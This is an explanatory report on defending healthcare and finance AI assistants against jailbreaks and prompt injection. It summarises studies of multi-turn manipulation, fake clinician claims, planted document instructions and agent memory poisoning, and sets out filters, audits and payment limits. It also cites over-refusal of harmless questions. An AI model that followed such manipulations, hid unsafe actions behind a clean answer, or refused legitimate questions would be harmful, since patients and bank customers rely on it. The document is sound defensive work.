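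Five runs per model are too few to rank the flagship models. Even five successes out of five would be consistent with a true rate of about 55%. The paper also reports 33 successes in 36 trials for its most harmful scenarios, but its list implies 45 such trials. The other results suggest that the paper swapped two groups and that the correct figure is 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which leads to the same conclusion.

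The attack requires unusual access. The researchers imagine a malicious browser extension or a compromised plug-in that alters the patient's message on its way to the model. Software that can do this in a browser can often change the displayed answer too, and then the choice of model makes no difference. The result matters more for hospitals whose models read outside documents, because those documents can also contain false guidelines, though the study didn't test this.

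The researchers also didn't involve real patients or clinicians. Their results show what the models would recommend, but someone would have to act on a recommendation for it to cause an injury. A patient normally needs a prescription to get thalidomide, so a doctor and a pharmacist would have a chance to stop the mistake. The study rates recommending red ginseng for diabetes as only moderately harmful, but patients can buy ginseng without anyone's approval, so they could more easily follow that advice and delay proper treatment.

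### When the patient keeps asking

In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested what happens when a patient doesn't accept the first answer. They extended each of 466 medical questions, about topics such as home treatments, doses and diagnoses, into a four-message conversation. In the weakest attack, the later messages followed a fixed sequence of urgency, false authority and emotional pressure. In the strongest, another language model read each answer and freely chose its next tactic.

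| Model and attack | Unsafe answers, message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed sequence | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free choice of tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, free choice of tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The two models responded similarly to the first message but very differently by the fourth. Claude's answers showed more suspicion as the pressure continued, and by the last message 38.8% of them explicitly identified the manipulation.

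Each column counts only the answers to that message. Claude's rate of unsafe answers was 4.1% for the final message but 31.8% for the opening question, so at least 31.8% of conversations included an unsafe answer. Because a patient may stop reading after the first answer, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer would be a more useful measure for a health service.

The first column also shows that many failures needed no attack. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers to 69.7% of the plain questions that invited a diagnosis. Persistence had much more effect on health misinformation, where the share of unsafe answers rose from 15.0% to 83.8%. Jailbreak defences won't fix unsafe answers to plain questions, so a hospital should test those questions separately.

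Neither model had a system prompt, and a real service with suitable instructions might do better. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. As judge, it received only the latest message and answer, so it could have misjudged answers that depended on earlier ones. The patients were simulated here too.

Sheoran and Hao also tried a classifier that added a warning to risky messages before the model read them. It cut the unsafe share at the fourth message from 78.8% to 26.6%, but it also flagged 45% of the harmless prompts in a general test of over-refusal. Those prompts didn't come from patients, so the false positive rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

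Other studies found similar weaknesses, but the rates depend heavily on what they count as harm. *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models with requests to violate medical ethics on eight themes. Direct requests almost never worked, while jailbreaks succeeded 82.1% of the time. Models failed far more often on Sheoran and Hao's plain questions, probably because many were patients' requests for advice, which a model is less likely to recognise as something to refuse.

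A model built for medicine isn't necessarily safer. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested 22 models in Japanese conversations based on medical ethics guidelines. According to Sheoran and Hao, it found that medical models were more vulnerable than commercial ones and that the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.5 as the conversations went on. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Extra medical training may add knowledge without making a model better at refusing.

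Unverified claims to be a doctor are a particular problem in healthcare. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) includes a test in which the user asks a medical model to endorse an unsafe order from an alleged clinician. The model can't verify from the text that the clinician exists, but a hospital can check if staff log in with their own accounts. The hospital should ignore any professional status that a user merely types.

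### Count severe harm separately

An ordinary attack success rate counts a slightly misleading answer and a fatal one equally. Lee, Jang and Choi therefore graded each answer from 0 to 4 for clinical harm. Their attack success rate is the share of attacks whose answers score 2 or higher, and they separately report the share that score 3 or higher.

Suppose a hospital's assistant gives a harmful answer in 40 of 100 attacks, and 10 of those answers are severe. One filter reduces the total to 20 but stops none of the severe answers. Another reduces the total to 30, of which 2 are severe. Most hospitals should choose the second filter, even though its attack success rate is higher.

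Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 models and found that a lower attack success rate didn't always mean fewer severe harms. Instructions planted in documents produced a larger share of moderate failures than instructions in the user's question did. Each document test gave the model the poisoned text directly, so the results don't show how often a hospital's search system would retrieve it.

The benchmark has 9,697 cases, but only 1,226 contain attacks. Its absolute rates are also hard to interpret because the automated judge returned unusable output for about 27% of the attack results, and the main figures count these as worst-case harm. A hospital could use the severity scale in its own tests, but should have clinicians grade the answers the judge can't grade.

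### What financial tests count as harm

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is the most detailed source for finance. Its 989 prompts, written with financial experts, cover seven areas: market abuse, financial crime, fraud, improper advice, discrimination in lending, false information, and crypto. An answer counts as harmful if at least two of three judging models classify it as giving usable instructions.

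Their score combines the judges' labels, a severity weight of one-third, two-thirds or one, and a reduction of up to 20% if the answer includes a legal or ethical disclaimer. With the published settings, an answer on which all three judges agree earns the following points.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Declines and offers a lawful alternative | +0.50 |
| Simply refuses | 0 |
| Harmful, low severity | −0.17 |
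| Harmful, medium severity | −0.33 |
| Harmful, high severity, with a disclaimer | −0.40 |
| Harmful, high severity | −0.50 |

A model's score is the average over all prompts, with a small deduction where the judges disagree. Giving disclaimers little credit is sensible, because a warning doesn't make a working fraud scheme less useful to a fraudster.

However, a single average can hide severe failures. A model that gives severely harmful help with half the prompts and offers lawful alternatives to the other half scores 0, the same as a model that refuses every time. The weights are also too close together for many banks, since a severe failure counts only three times as much as a minor one. A bank should report severe failures separately and could weight them by the money at stake.

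Dimino and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. If the first prompt failed, another model read the judges' feedback and tried again, for up to five rounds in total. These are five of the results.

| Model | ASR, one prompt | ASR, within two rounds | ASR, within five rounds | Score, one prompt | Score, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 76.3% | 95.9% | −0.211 | −0.266 |
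| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 65.0% | 80.1% | −0.248 | −0.271 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 89.0% | 98.9% | −0.266 | −0.304 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 92.4% | 98.3% | −0.298 | −0.321 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 95.5% | 98.6% | −0.339 | −0.363 |

The best model on the first prompt wasn't the best after five rounds. Part of the increase comes from the extra attempts, as was probably true in Cisco's conversation tests.

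Dimino and colleagues also conclude that longer attacks produce more severe answers, but their scores don't clearly show this. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the number of successes rose by 80% but the negative score grew by only 26%, so the later successes may have been milder than the first ones. Because the score also reflects things other than severity, a direct count of severe answers in each round would be needed to show whether longer attacks produce more of them.

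The starting rates were high partly because the test used a system prompt that instructed the model to act as a former criminal trader who explains financial crime without moral judgement. A bank's customer normally couldn't write that prompt, so the figures are weak evidence of how a bank's own assistant would respond to its customers.

These prompts also test only what a model will explain, so a bank has to write its own tests for the actions its assistant takes, such as changing the destination of a payment.

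A bank also needs to test whether its system answers lawful questions, such as those its compliance staff ask about money laundering. FORTRESS pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but an over-refusal score of 21.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 for risk and 1.4 for over-refusal. Both models are old, but the method still works. A bank could write similar pairs from its staff's real questions.

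### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

Healthcare and finance buyers may see AILuminate, an MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, in a supplier's documents. Goel, Parrish and colleagues presented version 0.5 in *AILuminate Security* on 15 October 2025. They tested 39 open-weight text models on 1,200 prompts, first in plain form and then with well-known jailbreak techniques. MLCommons reports that all 39 were less safe under attack than in normal use.

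In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. For specialised advice, the category closest to this section's subject, it fell from 84.9% to 64.6%. Thirty-five models received a lower grade under attack, and none did better than "Good".

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. In a check on attacked prompts, the judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. Correcting the attack result for those errors would reduce the share of harmful answers from about 40% to 19%. The same correction gives an impossible negative share for the plain prompts, so the judge's error rates must have been different there, and the exact size of the drop is unknown.

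Version 0.5 was a draft that used only single messages in English and didn't name the models it tested, so a buyer can't look up a product. MLCommons says the judge's error rates make it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. The organisation planned a full version for early 2026, but version 0.7, released that February, set out a method for classifying attacks and contained no new model scores. A supplier who cites AILuminate as proof of jailbreak resistance should therefore say which version it used and provide results for the exact model on offer.

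### Rules that require a control and rules that require an outcome

Some legal duties require a particular control, such as a log. Others require an outcome, such as adequate security, and the operator must choose and justify the method. None of the rules below requires a jailbreak filter by name.

| Rule | Controls required | Outcomes required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Automatic logs; a way for people to oversee and stop the system | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
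| DORA | Incident reports, regular tests, specified contract terms | Digital systems that withstand and recover from disruption | In application since 17 January 2025 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Risk analysis, individual user identities, records of system activity | Reasonable protection of electronic health information | In force; the government proposed stricter rules in January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on device software | None by itself, because guidance isn't binding | Evidence that the device is safe and effective, under the law behind the guidance | The main guidance on AI-enabled devices appeared as a draft in January 2025 |
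| US model-risk guidance for banks | None by itself | Sound management of the risks from models | Revised in April 2026; generative AI is outside its scope |

**The EU AI Act.** These three articles cover only high-risk systems. The listed uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The later date applies to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. An assistant that explains opening hours or card fees would normally fall outside both groups.

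Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of protection, including against inputs that attackers design to make the model fail, but doesn't specify a defence or an acceptable attack success rate.

Most of these duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system. A hospital that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on a general model can become the provider, and must then also meet the design requirements.

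Lee, Jun and colleagues write that European and FDA rules lack requirements for robustness against attacks. This is an overstatement for the EU, because Article 15 includes such a requirement, although it has yet to take effect for these systems and doesn't explicitly require red-teaming.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (**DORA**) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. A model that supports a bank's services is part of the technology the bank has to manage under the act, although the act doesn't mention jailbreaks. Most firms must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and supervisors select some firms for tests that imitate real attackers. A bank can include jailbreaks and planted documents in both kinds of test.

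DORA also requires contracts with technology suppliers to cover matters such as security and access to data. For critical or important functions, the firm needs a plan for leaving the supplier. A bank should include the model in that plan, because a model can be suspended suddenly, as Claude Fable 5 was.

In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital must normally have a specific agreement with a model supplier before sending it patient records. The rule requires records of system activity but doesn't explicitly require them to include every prompt and answer. It also lets organisations replace some of its measures with reasonable alternatives if they document why. The rule protects patient data but doesn't cover the safety of medical advice, so a fully compliant chatbot could still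 recommend a dangerous dose.

**FDA guidance.** The FDA's rules apply if the software counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. A tool that books appointments usually doesn't count. Some tools for clinicians are exempt if the clinician can independently check the reasons for a recommendation, but that exemption doesn't cover treatment advice to patients. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers consider threats such as poisoned data and inputs designed to make the model err. US law also requires makers of many connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

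**US model-risk guidance.** For 15 years, US banks followed guidance from 2011 on how to test and monitor their models. The revised version explicitly excludes generative AI and agents, so a bank can't use it as a ready-made standard for a chatbot. The bank's other duties still apply, including those on consumer protection, customer privacy and managing outside suppliers. The bank could also apply the guidance's basic methods voluntarily, for example by having people who didn't build the chatbot test it before launch.

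## Healthcare and finance: build the filter, the aligned model and the audit

Once a hospital or bank has identified its harms, attackers and legal duties, it has to choose its controls. A common recommendation for critical sectors is to combine an upstream filter, a model with alignment training and a downstream audit. These layers act at different times and on different evidence, and different organisations usually control them.

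| Layer | When it acts | Evidence | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream filter | Before the model answers | The message, the user's account, incoming documents | The hospital or bank |
| Aligned model | While it writes the answer or proposes an action | The conversation and any documents | The supplier |
| Downstream audit | Minutes to months later | Stored exchanges, actions, official records, complaints | The hospital or bank |

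Suppose a patient tells a hospital's AI assistant, over six friendly messages, that her doctor has doubled her dose. No message looks like an attack, so the filter lets them all through. The model accepts her claim and changes the dose in her record. The next morning, a pharmacist compares the assistant's changes with the signed prescriptions and finds that her new dose doesn't match.

Only the audit could have found this mistake, because the filter and the model don't recheck an exchange after it ends. But the patient may already have taken the extra tablets, so the hospital also needs controls that act sooner.

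### Who recommends this combination

Most of the support for building all three comes from general surveys. Wang and Luan group jailbreak defences into prompt screening, model alignment and system-level guardrails, which include continuous monitoring and control over an agent's tools and memory. Their classification doesn't show that a hospital needs all of these defences. Xu and colleagues compared five defences, but on a general set of harmful requests.

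*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) comes closer to advising critical sectors. It suggests, based on its own benchmark, that conservative methods may be justified where blocking attacks matters more than answering every harmless question. That may suit some banking tasks, but it is a poor rule for a hospital's patient line, where refusing a parent's question about an overdose could lead to a death.

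Wu and Lin (2025), in *Optimizing Safety Alignment and Jailbreak Defense for Large Language Models*, link a layered design to NIST's risk management framework and the EU AI Act. They report that one configuration scored 78.98% on checks based on the NIST framework and 67.16% on checks based on the Act. The researchers produced these scores themselves and the paper has not been peer reviewed, so the scores don't prove compliance.

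The legal rules in the previous section require some parts of this combination, such as logs and human oversight, but none requires all of it. Studies in both sectors show that models give harmful answers under attack, but there is much less evidence about which defences prevent them. Sheoran and Hao's warning classifier is one of the few defences tested on medical questions. The combination is a sensible starting point, but each institution has to test it against the harms its own systems could cause.

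### Upstream: check the user, the task and the documents

The hospital should limit what each user can do based on the role tied to their login. For example, a patient's session might let them book appointments and read their own record, while a nurse's session might cover the patients on one ward. The records system has to enforce these limits itself.

Next, the hospital can train a guard model on examples of the harms it faces, such as attempts to get a controlled drug or another patient's test results. The training data also needs harmless examples that use the same words. A question about a dangerous dose of paracetamol might come from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. A bank customer who asks how scammers persuade people to move money may be on the phone with one.

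For these questions, a filter needs more options than allowing and blocking. The hospital's assistant could give the emergency number immediately and transfer the conversation to a nurse. The bank's assistant could answer the question and offer to pause outgoing payments. Both responses are safe whatever the user intended, so the filter doesn't need to determine intent.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, tested Prompt Guard, a filter that only blocks. It stopped every attack, but it also refused all 250 questions in a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Luo and Han had found that Prompt Guard 2 barely affected answers to ordinary questions. The version, the settings or the type of question could explain the difference, so a hospital would need to test its own configuration.

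The assistant also reads letters, scans and web pages, which may contain planted instructions. Wu and Lin's design includes a gateway that labels each passage with its source and marks anything that looks like an instruction as a quotation. It also blocks actions prompted by untrusted text, unless the source is on an approved list. Wu and Lin tested the design with and without its main parts.

| Version | Success rate, long series of bad examples | Success rate, instructions in documents | Success rate, text added to a request |
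|---|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 62% | 88% | 57% |
| Guard model only | 31% | 42% | 29% |
| All layers | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| All layers except the document gateway | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| All layers except the rule-based refusal step | 19% | 33% | 18% |

As expected, the gateway seems to matter most against planted instructions. Without it, the guard model and the refusal step together did worse against them than the guard model alone (55% versus 42%), and the paper doesn't explain why. The figures support testing such a gateway but are too uncertain to predict its effect in a hospital.

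Medical documents are also hard to filter because they are full of legitimate instructions. A referral letter might tell a patient to stop taking a blood thinner five days before surgery. A gateway that removed every command would remove information the doctor needs. It is safer to let the assistant quote the letter but require a clinician to approve any change based on it.

### The model: retest after every change

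Most hospitals and banks choose a model, write its system prompt and perhaps fine-tune it on their own material. Each of these choices can change how often the model refuses.

A safety reminder in the system prompt is the easiest measure to add, but its value depends heavily on the model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a reminder cut the success of one attack by 96% on Llama 3 8B but by only 16% on Mistral 7B. Reminders can also make models refuse more harmless questions, and this effect varies too. When Mia and colleagues added a similar reminder, the share of harmless borderline questions refused rose from 8% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.4% to 4.8% on Qwen3.5-4B. All four are small models, so the exact figures won't transfer, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a prompt written for one model will work as well on another.

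Tuning a model for a hospital can teach it the hospital's terms and procedures, but it can also weaken refusals. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests after tuning and include real questions from staff and patients. Pratap and colleagues advise reporting as a main result any case where a defence makes things worse. Otherwise, an average improvement could hide a new weakness, for example on questions about children's doses.

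### Before delivery: compare the answer with the facts

An output filter that looks for dangerous language will miss a wrong dose in a polite sentence. A hospital can instead have a separate program find the drug and dose in the draft answer and compare them with the patient's prescription. This check catches a wrong dose whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it, so it doesn't have to recognise a jailbreak.

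The program may fail if the answer says "double your usual amount" instead of giving a number. A stricter design is safer for patients because the assistant inserts the dose directly from the prescription and can't write one itself. A bank's assistant can likewise insert a balance from the account system.

Some checks add much more delay than others. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a guard model added 0.82 seconds, while a second model that rewrote unsafe answers added almost 30 seconds. Few nurses in an emergency department would wait that long. A hospital could run the fast checks on every answer and save the slow ones for actions that can wait, such as sending a discharge letter.

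A person should approve any action that is hard to reverse. The approver needs to see the original prescription or invoice beside the proposed action, because a jailbroken model could write a misleading summary. A pharmacist who assumes that the filter and the model have already checked a change may approve it after a glance. A hospital can reduce this risk by making the pharmacist responsible for a specific check, such as whether the new dose matches a signed prescription.

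### A safe answer can hide an unsafe action

An agent may plan a task, search for information, save notes in its memory and use tools before it writes a final answer. Mia and colleagues tested how well the final answer reflects those earlier steps. They gave an agent harmful tasks and attacked different parts of the process. In some tests, they added a self-evaluation step that checked the final answer for harm.

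| Test | Harmful final answers | Unsafe steps before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | Planning: 26.0% |
| Attack on planning | 11.5% | Planning: 91.5% |
| Attack on planning, with self-evaluation | 0% | Planning: 93.6% |
| Attack on memory | 17.3% | Memory: 93.2% |
| Attack on memory, with self-evaluation | 0% | Memory: 95.7% |

The attack on planning more than tripled unsafe planning, but the share of harmful final answers fell slightly, so someone who read only those answers would have concluded that the attack did nothing. Self-evaluation removed every harmful answer but left the planning and memory as unsafe as before. Under the planning attack with self-evaluation, 78.6% of the agent's task-related tool uses were also unsafe.

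The agent ran on small open-weight models, and another model judged the results. Every task was harmful, so these rates don't predict how often a hospital's assistant would cause harm. The tools also had no real-world effects. But whatever the exact rates, a filter that replaces a harmful answer with a refusal can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, so a hospital can't rely on a supplier's benchmark score to rule them out. If the assistant doesn't need to remember anything between sessions, the simplest protection is to turn off its long-term memory.

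Chu also argues that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. This is almost true by definition, and real attacks often leave traces in several places, but it helps explain why reading conversations isn't enough. The audit also has to cover what the agent did, including its tool calls, its changes to memory and the documents it read first.

### What the audit should record

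In Wu and Lin's design, the system writes one record for every decision, containing the policy that applied, the thresholds, the filter's version, the features that triggered it, the decision, any permissions granted and the time. An investigator can use these records to work out why the system allowed something in March that it would block today.

For an agent, the hospital should add:

- the user's account and role, and the version of the model and system prompt
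- the source of every document the agent read
- everything the agent wrote to its memory or retrieved from it
- each tool call, with the exact values sent and the result
- the name of anyone who approved an action, and what that person saw

The model's stated reasoning can help an investigator, but it may be wrong or misleading, so records of actions should come from the systems that carried them out. If the assistant reports that it cancelled an appointment, the investigator can check the appointments system's records.

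The log also has to be protected against tampering by attackers or employees. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, that entry's code and every later code no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the hospital should copy the latest code every hour to a separate system that the assistant's administrators can't edit.

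A complete log is a risk because it holds symptoms, account numbers and messages that people wrote in distress, and a thief might gain more from stealing it than from misusing the assistant. Recording only scores and decisions would protect privacy, but then nobody could find a harmful answer that the filter had scored as safe.

A reasonable compromise is for the hospital to store the full text separately, encrypt it and delete it after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless an investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. The hospital can keep the decision and action records for longer, with the patient's name replaced by a code. It should also keep the source of each memory entry for as long as the agent can use that entry. Otherwise, it could not trace the cause of an attack that takes effect in the fourth month, when the full text may already be deleted. Reviewers should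 have to give a reason before opening the full text, and the hospital should log their access.

### Fifty thousand messages a day

The next problem is the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 50,000 messages a day, five of them malicious, and the filter catches 95% of the malicious ones, or 4.75 a day on average.

| False positive rate | Legitimate messages blocked per day | Share of alerts that are real attacks |
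|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 4,000 | 0.12% |
| 1.2% | About 600 | 0.8% |
| 0.38% | About 190 | 2.4% |

The first two rates come from Luo and Han's tests of their combined defences on harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Most of a hospital's messages are about things like parking and appointment times, so its actual rates should be lower. The lowest rate is the extra share of real traffic that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused. A hospital's traffic includes more questions about drugs and poisons than a general chatbot's, and its filter would look for different harms, so its rate could be higher or lower.

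Even at the lowest rate, about 40 of every 41 alerts are false, because attacks are so rare in this example that the small share of legitimate messages flagged by mistake greatly outnumbers them. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of real alerts only from 2.4% to 2.6%.

At five minutes each, the 195 alerts would take one person about 16 hours to review. A second automated check could reduce that time by reading the whole conversation, the user's role and the relevant prescription for each alert, which would be too slow to do for every message. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real attacks it sees and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms.

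| Arrangement | Alerts for staff per day | Real attacks among them | Legitimate messages blocked | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 195 | 4.75 | 190 | 16 hours |
| First check, then second check | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| More sensitive first check, then second check | 130 | 4.7 | 125 | 11 hours |

With the second check, almost a third of the alerts are real, and far fewer patients are denied an answer. The check delays only the 195 suspicious messages. But more attacks get through, about one every two days instead of one every four.

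In the last row, the first check flags 99% of attacks and 5% of legitimate messages. This catches about one extra attack every five days but adds almost ten hours of review a day. The extra review is probably not worthwhile for an assistant that only answers questions, but it might be if each attack could change a prescription.

These figures assume that the second check works as well on messages the first check flags as on other messages, but messages that are hard for one check to classify are likely to be hard for the next. The hospital should test the second check on a few hundred alerts from the first that clinicians have labelled.

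### Read the records where harm would appear

Reviewers also have to look for attacks that triggered no alert, and a random sample is a weak way to find them. If reviewers read 200 of the 50,000 messages each day, each message has a 0.4% chance of being read. If one attack every two days triggers no alert, they would find one about every 500 days.

Random samples still help reviewers find common problems, such as poor answers to ordinary questions. For rare attacks, reviewers should look where the damage would appear. Suppose the assistant changes 300 records a day. A program can compare all 300 with the signed orders, and a pharmacist can read 60 of them in full. The pharmacist would have a one-in-five chance of seeing any attack that led to a change, even if the program missed it. Complaints and corrections by staff are also worth reviewing.

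An automated reviewer can help, but it should work differently from the filter. If the same classifier does both jobs, the audit will miss the same mistakes the filter missed. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, avoided a similar problem by having people judge whether attacks had succeeded. If they had used an automated judge, a filter built on that judge would have looked perfect, because any attack that got past the filter would also have been judged a failure.

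Reviewers get tired too, and one who dismisses 40 false alarms before each real attack may start to dismiss everything. The hospital can mix a few invented attacks into the queue each week and measure how many the reviewers find. If they find 18 of 20 in the first hour of a shift and 11 of 20 in the last, shorter shifts may help more than another filter. Supervisors should use the results to fix the workload rather than to punish reviewers, who might otherwise start flagging everything.

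When a reviewer finds a real attack, someone on duty needs the authority to act. That person should disable the affected tool first, because switching off the whole assistant could leave patients without answers. The team can then preserve the log, search for the same document or memory entry in other sessions, and correct any records the attack changed. The team should also tell the affected patients and add the attack to the tests for the next release.

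The hospital also has to plan for the filter failing. Wu and Lin's system falls back to general advice and refuses risky topics if its guard model stops working. A patient line needs an exception for emergencies, such as a fixed message that gives the number to call and doesn't depend on any model.

### A bank's payment assistant

A bank's payment assistant needs the same three layers, but the most important controls are limits and approvals in the payment system. A payment limit holds even if an attacker has complete control of the model's output, whereas a refusal prevents a fraudulent payment only if the model recognises the fraud.

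Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year to get a bank's assistant to submit a payment, 5% succeed, and each success can take $20,000. The bank could lose $1 million a year. A model that halves the success rate would cut that to $500,000. If the payment system instead limits the assistant to $500 per customer per day, and the bank stops each fraud within a day, the loss can't exceed $25,000 even with the original model.

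The limit must apply to the total, or an attacker could send forty payments of $500. It should also account for related actions, since Chu warns that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm. For instance, an attacker might change the customer's phone number, add a new payee and then make a payment, with the confirmation code going to the new number. The bank could block new payees for 48 hours after any change of contact details. This would sometimes annoy honest customers with a new phone number, so they should be able to get the block lifted at a branch or by video call.

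Payments above the limit need approval outside the chat. The bank's app can show the payee and the amount, taken directly from the payment system, and ask the customer to confirm. For a company, a second employee can confirm the payment. If the instruction to change a supplier's bank details came from an invoice, that employee should call the supplier on a number already on file.

Customer approval won't stop a fraudulent payment if the fraudster has deceived the customer as well. Someone who believes a relative urgently needs money will willingly confirm the payment. The bank still needs its usual fraud checks, which assess the transaction regardless of how the customer requested it. It should also compare the fraud rate for payments made through the assistant with the rate for those made through its website. A higher rate for the assistant could reveal an unreported jailbreak.

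Alignment matters more for what the assistant writes. A payment limit won't stop it from revealing a customer's address or explaining how to hide the source of money. The account system's permissions can prevent it from revealing the address, but the bank has to rely on the model and its filters to block the explanation.

### Whether a narrow assistant is easier to defend

An assistant with one job is probably easier to protect than a general chatbot. In 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were among the best models, Wang and colleagues tested a related idea. They tried only to stop models from giving someone practical instructions for a lethal bomb that went beyond what is on Wikipedia.

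Every defence the researchers tested failed against at least one kind of attack. The defences included the ordinary safety training of seven commercial models and five existing classifiers. The researchers also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse known attacks. They resisted a collection of old jailbreaks and an attack in which another model keeps refining its prompts, but a new handwritten attack succeeded in 10% to 60% of attempts. An automated search that used token probabilities also broke two of the three versions, with success rates of 97% and 51%.

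The team then built its own classifier, which did better than the others. It read the request and the answer together and worked through a checklist. Participants in a public challenge found only six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve the classifier. Yet one of 321 existing jailbreaks consistently got past it.

The conditions were harder than those most operators face, because the attackers knew the defenders' prompts and could see token probabilities. The models are also out of date. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt a supplier who promises a nearly perfect filter for one subject.

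The study narrowed what the model had to refuse but left it free to discuss everything else, so attackers had a huge choice of subjects in which to hide a request. A hospital can instead narrow what the assistant may do. If an appointments assistant can only list free times and book or cancel for the logged-in patient, ordinary code can reject any other action. A jailbreak might make the assistant write bad medical advice, but it couldn't open another patient's record. The hospital could remove the risk of bad advice too by having the assistant choose from approved replies.

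An assistant that gives clinical advice can't have such a short list, because patients may ask about almost anything. It needs the full set of filters, checks and reviews. A hospital that wants both services should run them as separate assistants with separate permissions, so that someone who jailbreaks the one that gives advice can't use it to cancel an operation.
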